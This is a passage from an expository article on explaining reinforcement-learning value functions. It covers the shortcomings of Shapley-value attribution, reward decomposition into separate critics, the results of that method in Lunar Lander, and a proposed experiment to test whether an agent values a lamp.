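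Huang and Marques-Silva looked for cases in which an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one. They found them for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a published medical decision tree (19.7 per cent) and 82 of the 486 inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe (16.8 per cent). In five other classifiers, the proportion ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent. A critic is a regression model, not a classifier, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model with the same problem.

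The obvious defence is that the two measures describe different things. The average output in the example is 1.5, and learning that x₂ and x₃ are both 0 lowers the expected output to 0.5, so it makes sense to give them negative scores when explaining why the output is below average. Huang and Marques-Silva reject this defence because they see no way to interpret a score of 0 for the decisive feature that wouldn't mislead people. The defence seems right about what the scores measure, but people often want an explanation so they can learn what would change the output, and the scores will mislead them about that.

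The logical definition also has a problem when applied to critic networks. Almost any change to a network's input changes V slightly, so nearly every feature is relevant to V's exact value. An analyst would have to choose a tolerance, such as keeping V within half a point, and the list of relevant features would depend on that choice.

The same group of researchers has since tried to repair Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula but proposes new characteristic functions, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) continues this work. To see how a new function can help, let w(C) be 1 if the features in C guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature to C never changes w(C), so that feature's score is always 0. In the example, x₁ gets 1 and the other features get 0. The drawback is that the scores now divide up a guarantee and no longer add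 up to anything measured in reward.

The two approaches may be more closely related than the dispute suggests. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats a set of features as one player and the remaining features as another. It proves that searching for a small set that nearly preserves the output amounts to maximising a lower bound on that set's Shapley value.

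### Separate critics for separate rewards

Linearity is also what makes one of the best remedies possible. Many reward functions are sums of parts, such as a bonus for landing and a charge for fuel. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train a separate Q_c for each type of reward c, so that

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a).

Reward decomposition explains a choice between two actions by the difference in each Q_c, the value function for reward type c. When there are many types of reward, the explanation can be shortened to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For example, if an action is better by 6, 3 and 1 on three types and worse by 5 on a fourth, the advantage of 6 is enough to explain the choice.

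The paper doesn't attribute the separate values to features, but one can, and by linearity each feature's shares add up across the critics. The result is a table with a row for each reward and a column for each feature. For the agent at the door with shaped rewards, it looks like this:

| Source of reward | Key | Door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | +5 | +5 | 10 |
| Shaping | −10 | 0 | −10 |
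| Sum | −5 | +5 | 0 |

The bottom row gives the puzzling attribution of V′. The rows above it show that the key still helps with the door and that the attribution is negative only because of the shaping.

The separate critics have to be trained with care. An earlier method, HRA, trains each critic as if the agent will go on to maximise that critic's own reward. In a small grid world, an HRA agent directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold critic's estimates included gold to be collected later, and its treasure critic's included the treasure, so delaying was valued above finishing. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the next action with the highest total Q and update every critic as if the agent will take it. They prove that this converges to the right values when the estimates are stored in a table.

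In the game Lunar Lander, the separate values showed that the agents' decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, such as those for low speed and for being near the landing pad. Even close to the ground, the crash penalty hardly mattered. If the shaping rewards were purely potential-based, the shaping critic would output −Φ(s) for every action, and the differences between actions would be zero. So either they were not purely potential-based or the learned estimates were inaccurate.

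Decomposition can also expose plain errors. In Lunar Lander, some of the HRA critics predicted large positive returns from rewards that are never positive, an error the researchers traced to the optimiser. It would probably have been hard to see in the total value alone.

Some evidence suggests that reward decomposition helps people identify an agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined it with short summaries of the agent's behaviour. Participants found the separate rewards more useful than the summaries for identifying priorities, but the summaries helped further when two agents differed only slightly.

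Separate critics for "lamp" and "parcel" rewards would settle part of the question about the lamp. The +10 would appear in the lamp row if the reward is for the lamp itself, and in the parcel row otherwise. But if it appeared in the parcel row, we couldn't tell whether the lamp helps the agent find the parcel or merely indicates that it has arrived. Each row is still a complete and linear attribution, so the impossibility theorem applies to it.

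### Changing the feature

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out. For the two battery critics, it is enough to raise the charge from 4 to 4.1, which raises the first estimate from 8 to 8.2 and lowers the second to 7.6. Questions about larger changes, or about several features at once, take more evaluations, and some of the altered inputs may again be impossible.

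Evaluating the critic shows only how its output depends on its input. Setting f to 0 in that input lowers V from 10 to 0 in all three rooms, including the one where the lamp doesn't affect the return. To find out whether the lamp causes reward or only indicates it, one has to turn off the lamp in the environment, let the agent keep playing and record the reward it receives.

Whether the agent wants the lamp on is a question about its choices. One could test this by turning the lamp off and giving the agent a switch that turns it back on but deducts a point. An agent that reliably uses the switch when the lamp is useful, but not when the lamp is only a sign of reward, has learned the difference. If the agent never uses the switch, the result is harder to interpret. An agent that had no switch in training has an actor that never learned what switches do, so it may ignore this one even when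 the light would earn it 10 points.
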